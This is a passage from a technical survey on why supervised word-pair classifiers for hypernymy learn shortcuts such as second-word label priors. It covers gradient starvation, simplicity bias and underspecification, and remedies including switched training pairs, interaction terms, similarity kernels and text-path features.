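Random forests and classifiers with quadratic kernels can compare two words, so training could have produced a better rule, but after ordinary training they still accepted many switched pairs. Researchers have seen the same problem in neural networks for images and text, and most explanations come from that work.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are in the other two corners. The network learns positions instead of shapes, so it does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance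 when the shapes can be anywhere.

### Nested classes of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested classes. The widest class contains every possible rule, and the next contains only the rules that fit the training data. Some of these also work on an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. A smaller group also works on o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") tests, whose examples differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule belongs to this last group, while a shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails an o.o.d. test.

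The table applies this scheme to word pairs, for a dataset like BLESS in which few false pairs end in a category word. A random split is an i.i.d. test. The last two columns are o.o.d. tests, and the last one mixes true pairs with switched pairs.

| Rule for accepting (x, y) | Training data | Random split | Lexical split | Switched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every pair | fails | fails | fails | fails |
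| The pair was positive in training | works | fails | fails | fails |
| The word y was usually positive in training | works | works | fails | fails |
| The word y resembles known category words | works | works | works | fails |
| The word y is a hypernym of x | works | works | works | works |

The second rule overfits, because it rejects every true pair that wasn't in the training data. The third and fourth rules are both shortcuts, but a lexical split exposes only the third.

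Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources, one of which is the data. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a network can recognize most cows by detecting grass. Similarly, a word-pair classifier can recognize most true pairs by detecting category words. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely removes these opportunities for shortcuts.

The other source of shortcuts is the way classifiers learn. A classifier needs only features that separate the classes in its training data, not everything that defines a class. Image networks, for example, rely so heavily on texture that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The features a network learns depend on its design, its training data, the method of adjusting its weights and the loss function, which measures its errors. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss function, cross-entropy,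 encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

### When y predicts 95% of the labels

Suppose a training set has 1,000 word pairs, half of which end in a category word. If 95% of those pairs are true and 5% of the others are, a rule based only on the second word, y, gets 950 labels right.

The cross-entropy loss for a pair is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A classifier that knows nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 per pair. The best it can do from y alone is to predict "true" with a probability of 0.95 for category words and 0.05 for other words. Its average loss is then

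−0.95 · log 0.95 − 0.05 · log 0.05 = 0.199

The shortcut has removed 71% of the loss. Learning the relation could remove the rest, but would raise accuracy by only five points.

The incentive to learn the relation falls even more than the loss. Training changes each weight in proportion to the classifier's errors, where the error on a pair is the difference between the label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. Suppose the classifier also has a faint signal that is +1 for true pairs and −1 for false pairs. The pull on the weight of that signal is the sum of the sizes of all the errors. At the start, each error is 0.5 and the pull is 500. Once the classifier has learned to use y, the pull is

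950 · 0.05 + 50 · 0.95 = 95

The relation predicts the labels as well as before, but the pull towards learning it has fallen by 81%. The 50 exceptions now account for half of the pull and three-quarters of the loss. A flexible network can also remove that loss by memorizing the exceptions one by one, without learning anything about other pairs.

Adding 475 switched pairs to the training data, one for each true pair that ends in a category word, leaves 475 true and 500 false pairs that end in one. The average label prior of category words therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.49.

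| | Original training set | With switched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1,000 | 1,475 |
| Best accuracy from y alone | 95% | 66% |
| Loss per pair after learning y | 0.199 | 0.525 |
| Total loss after learning y | 199 | 775 |
| Pull towards the relation | 95 | 535 |

The training set has grown by less than half, but the incentive to learn the relation is more than five times as strong. Using y alone gives 66% accuracy, which is no better than rejecting every pair. A classifier without an interaction term still can't learn the relation, however strong the incentive.

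### Simple rules first

The example assumes that the classifier learns to use y before it learns the relation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks learn simple features first. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight cuts it takes to separate the classes. A simple feature needs one cut, with positive examples on one side and negative on the other. Their most complex features need six cuts, because positive and negative examples alternate in seven bands.

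In one experiment that closely resembles the word-pair example, the data had one simple feature that predicted 95% of the labels and many seven-band features that each predicted all of them. Networks of six different sizes reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%. When the researchers shuffled the values of the simple feature among the test examples, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the networks weren't using the other features at all. They could have learned those features, because networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data.

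The six networks classified 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples correctly and had fitted most of the exceptions, but what they learned from the exceptions didn't help on new examples. This looks like the memorization described above.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to predict the label almost perfectly, but several standard image networks used only the digit.

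These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier studies used partly artificial data because researchers had no general definition of a feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, on images in which texture matters, networks learn from a few low-frequency components (the coarse patterns), although the many high-frequency ones predict the labels better.

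### A shortcut against a combination

In the word-pair case, the shortcut depends on one word, while the relation depends on the combination of both. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this kind of problem mathematically. Each example has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The correct label is positive if the first two inputs differ, so neither is informative without the other. The third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise. For word pairs, the first two inputs would roughly correspond to the topics of x and y, and the third to whether y is a category word.

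If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, a network with one hidden layer provably ends up right on nearly all ordinary examples and wrong on nearly all exceptions. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the intended combination of features if there were no shortcut. The network's responses to the shortcut and to the combination both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network fits most examples using the shortcut, the remaining error is too small for its response to the combination to keep growing.

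The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified case with one neuron. The shortcut levels off, and the response to the combination then grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

With 5% exceptions, 2λ(1 − λ) is 0.095, which is also the pull per pair in the example with 1,000 pairs. If the combination starts at a strength of 0.01, their formula for the time until it overtakes the shortcut gives the following values. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

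| Share of exceptions | Growth rate R | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

The formula leaves out how neurons affect each other, so the differences between the rows matter more than the times themselves. In a simulation of a full network with 100 inputs and 10% exceptions, the combination stayed suppressed throughout the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar show. With a larger share of exceptions, the network learned the combination, but other neurons still responded to the shortcut.

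### Gradient starvation

The drop in the pull from 500 to 95 is an example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for when frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. More precisely, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified, linear model of a network when two features differ in strength and training on one affects the other.

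They also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men, so gender was a useful shortcut. The network was right on 94.6% of test photographs overall, but on only 40.4% of those showing blond men. Replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on the network's outputs, tuned separately for each hair colour, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2%. The training photographs therefore contained enough information to classify blond men much more accurately.

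Their experiment with coloured digits is less clear. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images. In the test, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7%. However, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only the shapes could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was the better predictor in training, so even a perfect learner would have relied on it. The result shows that relying on a shortcut can greatly reduce test accuracy, but not whether the network did so because of starvation or because it made sensible use of the training data.

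Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, argue that a strong shortcut does not always prevent a network from learning the intended rule. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the network at any point correctly labelled all 2,048 test sequences, for which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. The table shows the share of the 30 runs in each setting that succeeded.

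| Shortcut agrees with the label | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The smaller network follows the pattern that starvation predicts, but the larger one does the opposite. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the shortcut fits most examples almost perfectly, the remaining errors come mostly from the exceptions. When the shortcut is right 90% of the time, they expect the exceptions to have at least nine times the influence of the other examples. The measured ratio was about 9 in the smaller network and 17 in the larger one. The larger network can apparently use the concentrated signal from the exceptions to reorganize itself, although they note that their evidence for this is correlational.

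The shortcut can't explain the 0% in the first row, because it agrees with the label only half the time there and is therefore useless. Checking whether the sum of five numbers is odd is hard to learn from scratch, and a partly correct rule may help the network get started. Solutions could also be unstable. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut. The 0% result is a reason not to assume that balanced data are always best, but it doesn't show that switched pairs would harm a word-pair classifier. Retraining with such pairs helped the random forest of Santus and colleagues.

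### Predictiveness and availability

Training can also favour a feature because it is easy to extract from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They created data with a core feature that predicted 90% of the labels and a shortcut feature that predicted fewer but was larger in scale. Because the two features were correlated, even an optimal classifier would partly use the shortcut, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than the optimal classifier did.

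When the shortcut's scale was 64 times that of the core feature, networks relied on the shortcut too much even when it predicted only 85% of the labels. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut, and linear models were nearly unbiased. A mathematical analysis of simplified two-layer networks showed the same difference between linear networks and those using ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

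The second word of a pair is easy for a network to use because its vector is a direct input, while the relation between the two words appears only in products of numbers from their vectors. The network may therefore rely on the second word even if the relation predicts the labels better.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) suggests that predictivity and availability are hard to separate, since it found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut agreed with the label more often. If the same is true of word pairs, adding switched pairs would make category words both less predictive and less available. Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the usual view attributes it to network design or the training process, but another study found that networks with random weights already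 favour simple functions because of ReLU and similar activation functions.

### How much data makes the relation worth learning?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as storing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe but needs more corrections, and the number of corrections grows with the amount of data.

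In the example with 1,000 pairs, predicting labels from y alone takes about 0.29 extra bits per pair. Suppose describing the relation takes 2,000 more bits than listing the category words. The relation then takes fewer bits in total once the training set has more than about 7,000 pairs. When switched pairs are included, the shortcut takes 0.76 extra bits per pair, and the threshold falls to about 2,600 pairs. A dataset the size of LEDS, with 2,770 pairs, would be too small to favour the relation in the first case and just large enough in the second.

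Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits in which colour was a shortcut. They calculated how much data a network should need to switch from colour to shape, then trained networks on different amounts of data to find the actual switching point. Across this and a second experiment, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed more gradually.

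In the second experiment, the images also had watermarks that showed their source. With enough data, the networks switched from using the shapes to using the watermarks, which were more complex but unreliable, so more data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a network first learns from other data, makes complex rules easier to learn. Good word vectors might likewise make hypernymy easier to learn.

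### Several rules with the same score

If a dataset has no exceptions to the shortcut, a classifier that uses the shortcut and one that uses the relation will score equally well on a test drawn from the same data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that score equally well on such a test. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, can then determine how a classifier behaves on other data.

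They trained 50 image networks that differed only in the seed, the number that controls these random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

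Random variation also affects more recent results. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares language models that differ only in their pretraining seed. After identical further training on facts about invented people, the models' accuracy on questions that required combining two facts ranged from 21% to 32% for models with 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% for models with 410 million.

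Underspecification explains why similar classifiers behave differently, but not why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment all relied on the same simple feature. Those networks would also have scored higher on the ordinary test by using the complex features, so the data did favour one rule. Researchers could test the word-pair case by retraining a classifier with several seeds and comparing match errors. A wide spread would point to underspecification, while uniformly high errors would suggest a consistent bias or a classifier without an interaction term.

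### When the label prior is the right answer

Using a word's label prior is not always a mistake. If the test has the same mix of pairs as the training data and a classifier isn't certain about the relation, the best decision combines the prior with the evidence about the particular pair:

odds that (x, y) is true = prior odds for y · strength of the evidence

Suppose a pair containing "animal" has a prior probability of 0.8 of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the vectors of "animal" and an unfamiliar word provide weak evidence against the pair that is half as common among true pairs as among false ones. This lowers the odds to 4 · 0.5 = 2, or a probability of 0.67, so accepting the pair is still right more often than not. A classifier that ignored the prior would reject the pair and do worse on average.

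If only 4 of 20 test pairs ending in "animal" are true, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The same evidence halves these odds to 0.125, a probability of 0.11, so the classifier should reject the pair. A classifier that still uses the old prior will accept it, because the prior affects the result unless the evidence is conclusive.

### Did the training data specify an intended rule?

Calling a rule a shortcut assumes that the classifier should have learned a different rule, but one can object that the training data don't specify which. If every training pair ending in "animal" is true, accepting all such pairs fits the data perfectly. No learner can generalize without assumptions, and the data don't support the researcher's assumptions over the classifier's. Geirhos and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that their network couldn't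 have inferred from its training pictures that shape mattered more than position.

Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network learns from a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow, so following the arrows gives the right answer for every game in the book. They argue that learning the arrows is a problem only because training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess, although the games contain the information it would need.

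The objection is strongest when the training data contain no exceptions. The choice of data is then at fault, because nothing in the labels favours the relation over the shortcut. The objection is weaker when exceptions exist. In the 95% example, the relation fits all 1,000 labels and the rule based on y fits only 950, so the data favour the relation. Under similar conditions, Shah and colleagues' networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about five points lower than they could have, even on an ordinary test.

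The intended rule can also come from outside the training data. The definition of hypernymy makes (rifle, animal) false whether or not a dataset includes it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating such requirements and testing for them, and switched pairs are one way to test this one. The label prior may be good enough for sorting more pairs from the same source as BLESS, but it is a shortcut if the classifier is meant to recognise hypernymy.

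This reply works less well for the broader relation of lexical entailment. Turney and Mohammad's two definitions give different labels to pairs such as (glass, fragile), and under either definition the two researchers sometimes labelled the same pair differently. People would have to agree on the intended rule for such borderline pairs before they could say that a classifier had failed to learn it.

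## Which changes to data, features or model make a classifier use both words?

A classifier will compare two words only if its score can depend on their combination and comparing them improves its fit to the training data. Some researchers changed the mix of training pairs, some added an interaction term to the model, and others gave the classifier sentences that contain both words.

### Adding switched pairs to the training data

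Santus and colleagues added 3,200 switched pairs, labelled as random, to the original 9,600 pairs and retrained their random forest. The switched pairs reused the words of the 3,200 true hypernym pairs, so "animal" now came second in false pairs about as often as in true ones. The retrained forest accepted 576 of the 6,400 pairs now labelled random as hypernyms. Even if all 576 were switched pairs, it accepted 18% of the switched pairs, whereas the original forest had accepted up to 100%.

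F1 over the three classes was 90.7% before retraining and 84% after, but only the second test included switched pairs. If the original forest had accepted every switched pair in that test, at most half of the pairs it labeled as hypernyms would have been right, so retraining probably raised the score on the harder test. But it probably also made the forest reject many true hypernym pairs. If F1 is close to accuracy here, 84% on 12,800 pairs means about 2,000 errors, and the wrongly accepted pairs account for only 576 of them.

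In the companion paper on ROOT13, the earlier version with 13 features, Santus and colleagues say that the same retraining removed the problem "without any sensible loss in accuracy", but they give no figures. Both versions are random forests and started from 9,600 pairs drawn from the same three datasets. ROOT13 has four extra features, two of which describe the pair jointly: how often the words occur near each other, and how many of their top contexts they share. These might make (dog, vehicle) easier to reject. The ROOT13 remark may also refer to accuracy on the original pairs, in which case the two papers don't conflict. The ROOT9 result is safer to rely on because it comes with figures.

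The forest could classify the original pairs well with little comparison of the two words. When Santus and colleagues removed both measures of shared contexts from the 13 features, F1 on these pairs fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%.

Vylomova and colleagues added two false pairs to the training data for every true one. One was the true pair reversed, and the other was a switched pair, made by replacing one word with a random word from the same relation. Their classifiers could learn from these examples because they used a kernel that can compare the two words. The table shows precision and relative recall on the random-pair test before and after retraining.

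| Relation | Precision | Relative recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | 0.13 → 0.95 | 0.96 → 0.84 | 0.24 → 0.89 |
| Event | 0.44 → 0.93 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.91 |
| Hypernym | 0.95 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.91 |
| Collective noun | 0.43 → 0.97 | 0.74 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Prefix "re" | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.29 → 0.13 | 0.44 → 0.23 |

The part classifier improved greatly, while the hypernym classifier got slightly worse. With about 390 true hypernym pairs in the test, the figures imply that the retrained hypernym classifier wrongly accepted about 16 fewer pairs but missed about 31 more true ones. It had little to gain from retraining because it already rejected nearly all random pairs. Retraining might have helped on switched pairs, but the test didn't include any.

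Some of the lost recall may come from wrong labels. A random switch can turn (dog, animal) into (cat, animal), which is true but is labeled false in the training data. This will happen most often with broad words like "animal", which cover many of the other words in the dataset.

As random pairs were added to a test set that shared no words with the training set, the retrained classifiers lost only a little precision, unlike the original ones. The retrained classifiers had much lower recall throughout, but their F1 was higher with five times as many random pairs as related ones. Retraining can therefore help even on words not seen in training, but the original classifiers might be preferable for finding most of the true pairs.

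### The same training data with and without an interaction term

Adding switched pairs to the training data can't fix a classifier whose score is the sum of a separate part for each word. Two groups tested this on ROOT09, a dataset of 12,762 pairs that includes the switched pairs of Santus and colleagues.

Shwartz and Dagan (2016), in *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations*, trained a linear support vector machine on concat to sort the pairs into hypernyms, co-hyponyms and random pairs. Its F1 was 0.91 on co-hyponyms but only 0.25 on hypernyms, below the 0.40 it would have scored by labelling every pair a hypernym. A neural network with one hidden layer, which can represent an interaction between the two words, reached 0.45 on hypernyms with the same input and training pairs. Both conditions therefore matter, although 0.45 is still a poor score.

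The network still relied on single words. Shwartz and Dagan examined 562 test pairs that it got wrong but a system with additional evidence got right. In 405 of them, the network had predicted the most frequent label of one of the words, usually the second. It accepted (toaster, vehicle) because "vehicle" mostly came second in true pairs, and it rejected (rice, grain) because "grain" mostly came second in random pairs. Adding one switched pair for each true pair balances the dataset as a whole, but individual words can still have uneven label priors, especially after a random split into training and test pairs.

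Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, kept the classifier linear and changed its input. They multiplied the two word vectors number by number and added the 300 products to the usual input. With concat, the score becomes

score(x, y) = u · x + v · y + Σᵢ mᵢxᵢyᵢ + c

The new sum is an interaction term. If all the weights mᵢ are equal, it is proportional to the dot product x · y. Different weights let some dimensions count more than others. The term adds 300 weights, compared with 90,000 for all possible products between the two vectors.

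The table shows their best F1 scores with and without such terms. Some of the best classifiers used squared differences, which also contain the term xᵢyᵢ, instead of products. In the last row, the test nouns come from a topic, such as vehicles, that was absent from the training data.

| Test | Linear | Linear, with products | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT09, random split | 65.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
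| ROOT09, lexical split | 66.0 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| BLESS, random split | 83.8 | 89.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| BLESS, lexical split | 70.6 | 74.5 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| BLESS, new topic | 69.9 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

On ROOT09 with a random split, a linear classifier given only y scored 68.5, and adding x without an interaction term didn't improve this. Adding both x and the products of x and y raised the score by 16 points over the one-word classifier. The gain was smaller on BLESS, where single words predict more of the labels. Nonlinear classifiers gained less under random splits because they can already form products.

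The best linear classifier on ROOT09 under the random split used the sum of the two word vectors together with their products. Both stay the same when the words change places, so this classifier must give (dog, animal) and (animal, dog) the same label. It could still score 84.6 because ROOT09 was built from hypernyms, co-hyponyms, random pairs and switched pairs, without reversed pairs as a class of negatives. A classifier that uses the concatenated vectors with their products can give the two orders different labels.

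### Removing examples of common category words

A researcher can also remove some of the true pairs instead of adding false ones. In *Undersampling Improves Hypernymy Prototypicality Learning*, Washio and Kato trace the focus on y, the second word, to the structure of resources like WordNet. A general word has many hyponyms, but a specific word has only a few hypernyms, so the same second words recur. In the true pairs of HyperLex, the median hypernym occurs once and the most frequent one occurs 62 times.

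To test this explanation, they made the imbalance worse by adding more WordNet pairs for the ten most frequent hypernyms. Precision rose, but recall and F1 fell, apparently because the classifiers did worse on less common hypernyms.

As a remedy, they limit how many true pairs each hypernym can have. The limit is the third quartile, the number of pairs that three-quarters of the hypernyms don't exceed. If a hypernym has more, they keep a random selection of its pairs. The table shows the effect on F1 for logistic regression on concat.

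| Dataset | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLex | 0.775 → 0.773 | 0.649 → 0.702 |
| EVALution | 0.585 → 0.556 | 0.526 → 0.556 |
| LEDS | 0.794 → 0.790 | 0.699 → 0.733 |

The classifiers improved on new words and got slightly worse on familiar ones, as one would expect if they had memorized less. They also gave more weight to x. On EVALution, its average squared weight rose from 47% to 75% of y's.

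Giving x more weight doesn't make the classifier compare x with y, because the score is still additive and the four-pair proof still applies. Washio and Kato present their method as a way to recognize unfamiliar category words better, not as a way to learn the relation. Undersampling may not change a label prior much. In the invented training set, keeping only two of the four true pairs that end in "animal" lowers the word's prior from 0.8 to 0.67, but without the one false pair, the prior would stay at 1.

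### Building similarity into the model

Levy and colleagues designed a kernel that includes the similarity between the two words of a pair. It compares a new pair (x, y) with a training pair (xₛ, yₛ):

K = [(x · y)(xₛ · yₛ)]^(α/2) · [(x · xₛ)(y · yₛ)]^((1 − α)/2)

The first bracket contains the similarities within each pair, and the second contains those between the pairs. The setting α, from 0 to 1, determines how much each bracket counts. With α = 0.5, K is the geometric mean of the four cosines.

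Suppose the training pair is (dog, animal), with a cosine of 0.6 between its words. For (wolf, animal), let the cosine within the pair be 0.5 and the cosine between "wolf" and "dog" be 0.7. Then K = (0.5 · 0.6 · 0.7 · 1)^(1/4) = 0.68. For (rifle, animal), let the cosine within the pair and the cosine between "rifle" and "dog" both be 0.1. Then K = (0.1 · 0.6 · 0.1 · 1)^(1/4) = 0.28. So (rifle, animal) gets less support from (dog, animal) than (wolf, animal) does, even though all three pairs end in the same word.

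The kernel differs from the linear one in two ways. It multiplies the similarities between the pairs instead of adding them, so (sofa, animal) can no longer add up support from two different training pairs. And because x · y is the same in every comparison, we can take it out of the sum over training pairs:

score(x, y) = (x · y)^(α/2) · T(x, y) + c

T(x, y) contains everything that doesn't directly involve x · y. A low similarity between the two words shrinks the evidence from the training pairs and moves the score towards c, but can't reverse that evidence. The classifier therefore rejects unrelated pairs only if c is negative.

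With this kernel and a Gaussian kernel on diff, match error fell to 0.618 times recall. At a recall of 0.8, the classifiers still accepted about 49% of switched pairs, down from 75%. F1 under the lexical split changed less consistently. Compared with the better of the two linear classifiers, the similarity kernel gained 9 points on LEDS and 2 on BLESS but lost more than 5 on the Turney set. Comparing the words should help most on LEDS, the only one of the five datasets whose negatives are mainly switched pairs. On the others, a classifier could become much better at rejecting switched pairs without a visible change in F1.

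Roller and Erk kept the detector for category words and added similarity to it. Their method works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier on concat and use its learned weights as a detector p, a direction in the vector space that marks typical hypernyms.
2. Record four numbers for each pair: the similarity x · y, the detector's values y · p and x · p, and the difference between those two values.
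3. Remove the part of every word vector that lies along p, and rescale the vectors to length 1. If p has length 1, this means replacing x with x − (x · p)p.
4. Repeat with the new vectors, for up to six rounds in total, and train a final classifier with a curved boundary on all the recorded numbers.

After the removal, a new detector has to use other signs of a hypernym. On BLESS, the first detector mostly found "such as" contexts, and the second added ones like "including animal". By the fourth round, the contexts no longer showed an obvious pattern. Removing p also changes the similarity feature, which from the second round on excludes whatever the first detector measured.

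The final classifier can combine the features to accept (cat, animal) because the words are similar and "animal", but not "cat", looks like a hypernym. The table compares the F1 scores of several methods in Roller and Erk's experiments, where the training and test data share no words.

| Dataset | Accepting every pair | Cosine | Concat | Similarity kernel | Roller and Erk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
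| LEDS | 0.67 | 0.787 | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.901 |
| BLESS | 0.17 | 0.208 | 0.612 | 0.488 | 0.631 |
| Medical pairs | 0.14 | 0.168 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.260 |
| Turney | 0.66 | 0.676 | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.697 |

The similarity kernel did worse than concat on BLESS here, but better in Levy and colleagues' own test. The two groups used different vectors and splits, so the kernel's effect on BLESS is uncertain. Roller and Erk's method was best or close to best on every dataset, but a simpler linear classifier that combined concat with differences and squared differences also scored 0.631 on BLESS.

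Roller and Erk also left out each type of feature in turn. Without similarity, F1 fell by 10 points on LEDS and 6 on BLESS. Without the detector values, it fell by 14 points on BLESS but rose by about 1 on LEDS, where the same words occur in true and false pairs. How much each type of feature helps therefore depends on which false pairs the dataset contains. Washio and Kato applied their undersampling to the detector step and raised the method's F1 by 3 to 4.5 points on three datasets, so a better detector and an interaction term can complement each other.

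Rei, Gerz and Vulić (2018), in *Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network*, used a neural network that looks at each word in the light of the other. It calculates a mask from y, with values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the vector of x by it:

x′ = x ⊙ σ(Wy + b)

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and W and b are learned. Given (seal, animal), the mask can keep the features of "seal" related to nature and suppress those related to stamps or wax. The network masks y using x in the same way, passes the two results through separate layers, multiplies the outputs together and calculates a score. Because the layers for x and y differ, the order of the words matters.

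Rei and colleagues tested the network on the human ratings in HyperLex. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the network orders the pairs as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Under a lexical split the network reached 0.475, compared with 0.399 for ridge regression on concat. Adding ten measures based on word counts raised it to 0.495, and training first on about 145,000 pairs from WordNet and a paraphrase database raised it to 0.544. They limited these extra pairs to ten per word to avoid biasing the network towards particular words. They don't say whether they removed the test words from the extra pairs, so 0.544 may not be a strict lexical-split result.

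### Is similarity enough?

The cosines Vu and Shwartz calculated show that co-hyponyms in BLESS are on average much more similar to each other than a word is to its hypernym.

| Relation | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Co-hyponym | 0.426 |
| Part | 0.323 |
| Attribute | 0.304 |
| Event | 0.296 |
| Hypernym | 0.279 |
| Random | 0.141 |

A similarity threshold between 0.141 and 0.279 would separate many hypernyms from random pairs, but it would accept even more of the co-hyponyms. The successful methods therefore combine similarity, which excludes (car, animal), with a detector for category words, which excludes (dog, cat).

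Two words can be related, and the second can be a category word, without the pair being a case of hypernymy. "Wheel" and "vehicle" fit this description, but a wheel isn't a vehicle. Rei and colleagues' network made a similar mistake when it gave (kid, parent) a score of 8.00, compared with 0.52 from people, which they attributed to the similarity of the two words. Such errors aren't inevitable, since the network correctly gave (wing, airplane) a very low score.

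Some methods that include similarity may do little more than measure it. Vu and Shwartz tested the similarity kernel on an unfamiliar topic in another dataset, K&H+N. It labelled every pair either hypernym or random, though the dataset also contained parts and co-hyponyms, so it was only separating related from unrelated pairs. It still had the highest score of the methods tested there, 48.9.

### Reading the text that links the two words

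Sentences that contain both words preserve information about how the words are linked, which separate word vectors lose. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* describes a path-based network called HypeNET. It uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, to turn each path of grammatical links between the two words into a vector. HypeNET then averages these vectors, giving more weight to more frequent paths.

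In the combined version, the network places this average between the two word vectors and applies a single linear layer. Its score therefore has the form

score(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + p(x, y) + c

where p(x, y) comes from the sentences. The word vectors alone would give an additive score, and the text supplies the interaction term. Label priors still affect the answer through b(y), but strong evidence from the text can outweigh them.

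Shwartz and Dagan report that on ROOT09, the path-only version had an F1 of 0.66 on hypernyms, compared with 0.45 for the network that used only word vectors. Combining paths and word vectors raised the average F1 over all relations from 0.716 to 0.813. On BLESS, which has no switched pairs, the same change raised it only from 0.889 to 0.893.

The combined version had an F1 of 0.70 under HypeNET's lexical split, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.62. Rei and colleagues later reached 0.84 on this split without linking sentences, and reported 0.81 for Roller and Erk's method. Vectors for single words can therefore contain more useful information than Levy and colleagues suspected. But the false pairs in this dataset are related in some other way, so the result doesn't show which method would better reject (rifle, animal).

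The main drawback of using text is limited coverage. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan included only pairs connected by at least two different paths in their text, so their scores don't measure performance on pairs that never occur together. Even among the included pairs, scarce evidence caused most of the misses. In a sample of 50 true pairs that the network rejected, 80% had occurred together fewer than 25 times, while the true pairs it accepted had occurred together about 100 times on average.

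Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018), in *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, used no training labels, so there were no label priors to learn. They searched a large collection of news text and Wikipedia for Hearst patterns and counted how often each pair appeared in them. They found 431,000 different pairs built from 243,000 terms, only about seven in every million possible pairs.

To score the missing pairs, they converted the counts to PPMI and compressed the table with singular value decomposition. Words that appear in similar patterns then get similar vectors, so the method can give a high score to a pair that is missing from the table. This raised average precision on BLESS from 0.45 to 0.76, while the best measure based on ordinary contexts reached 0.19.

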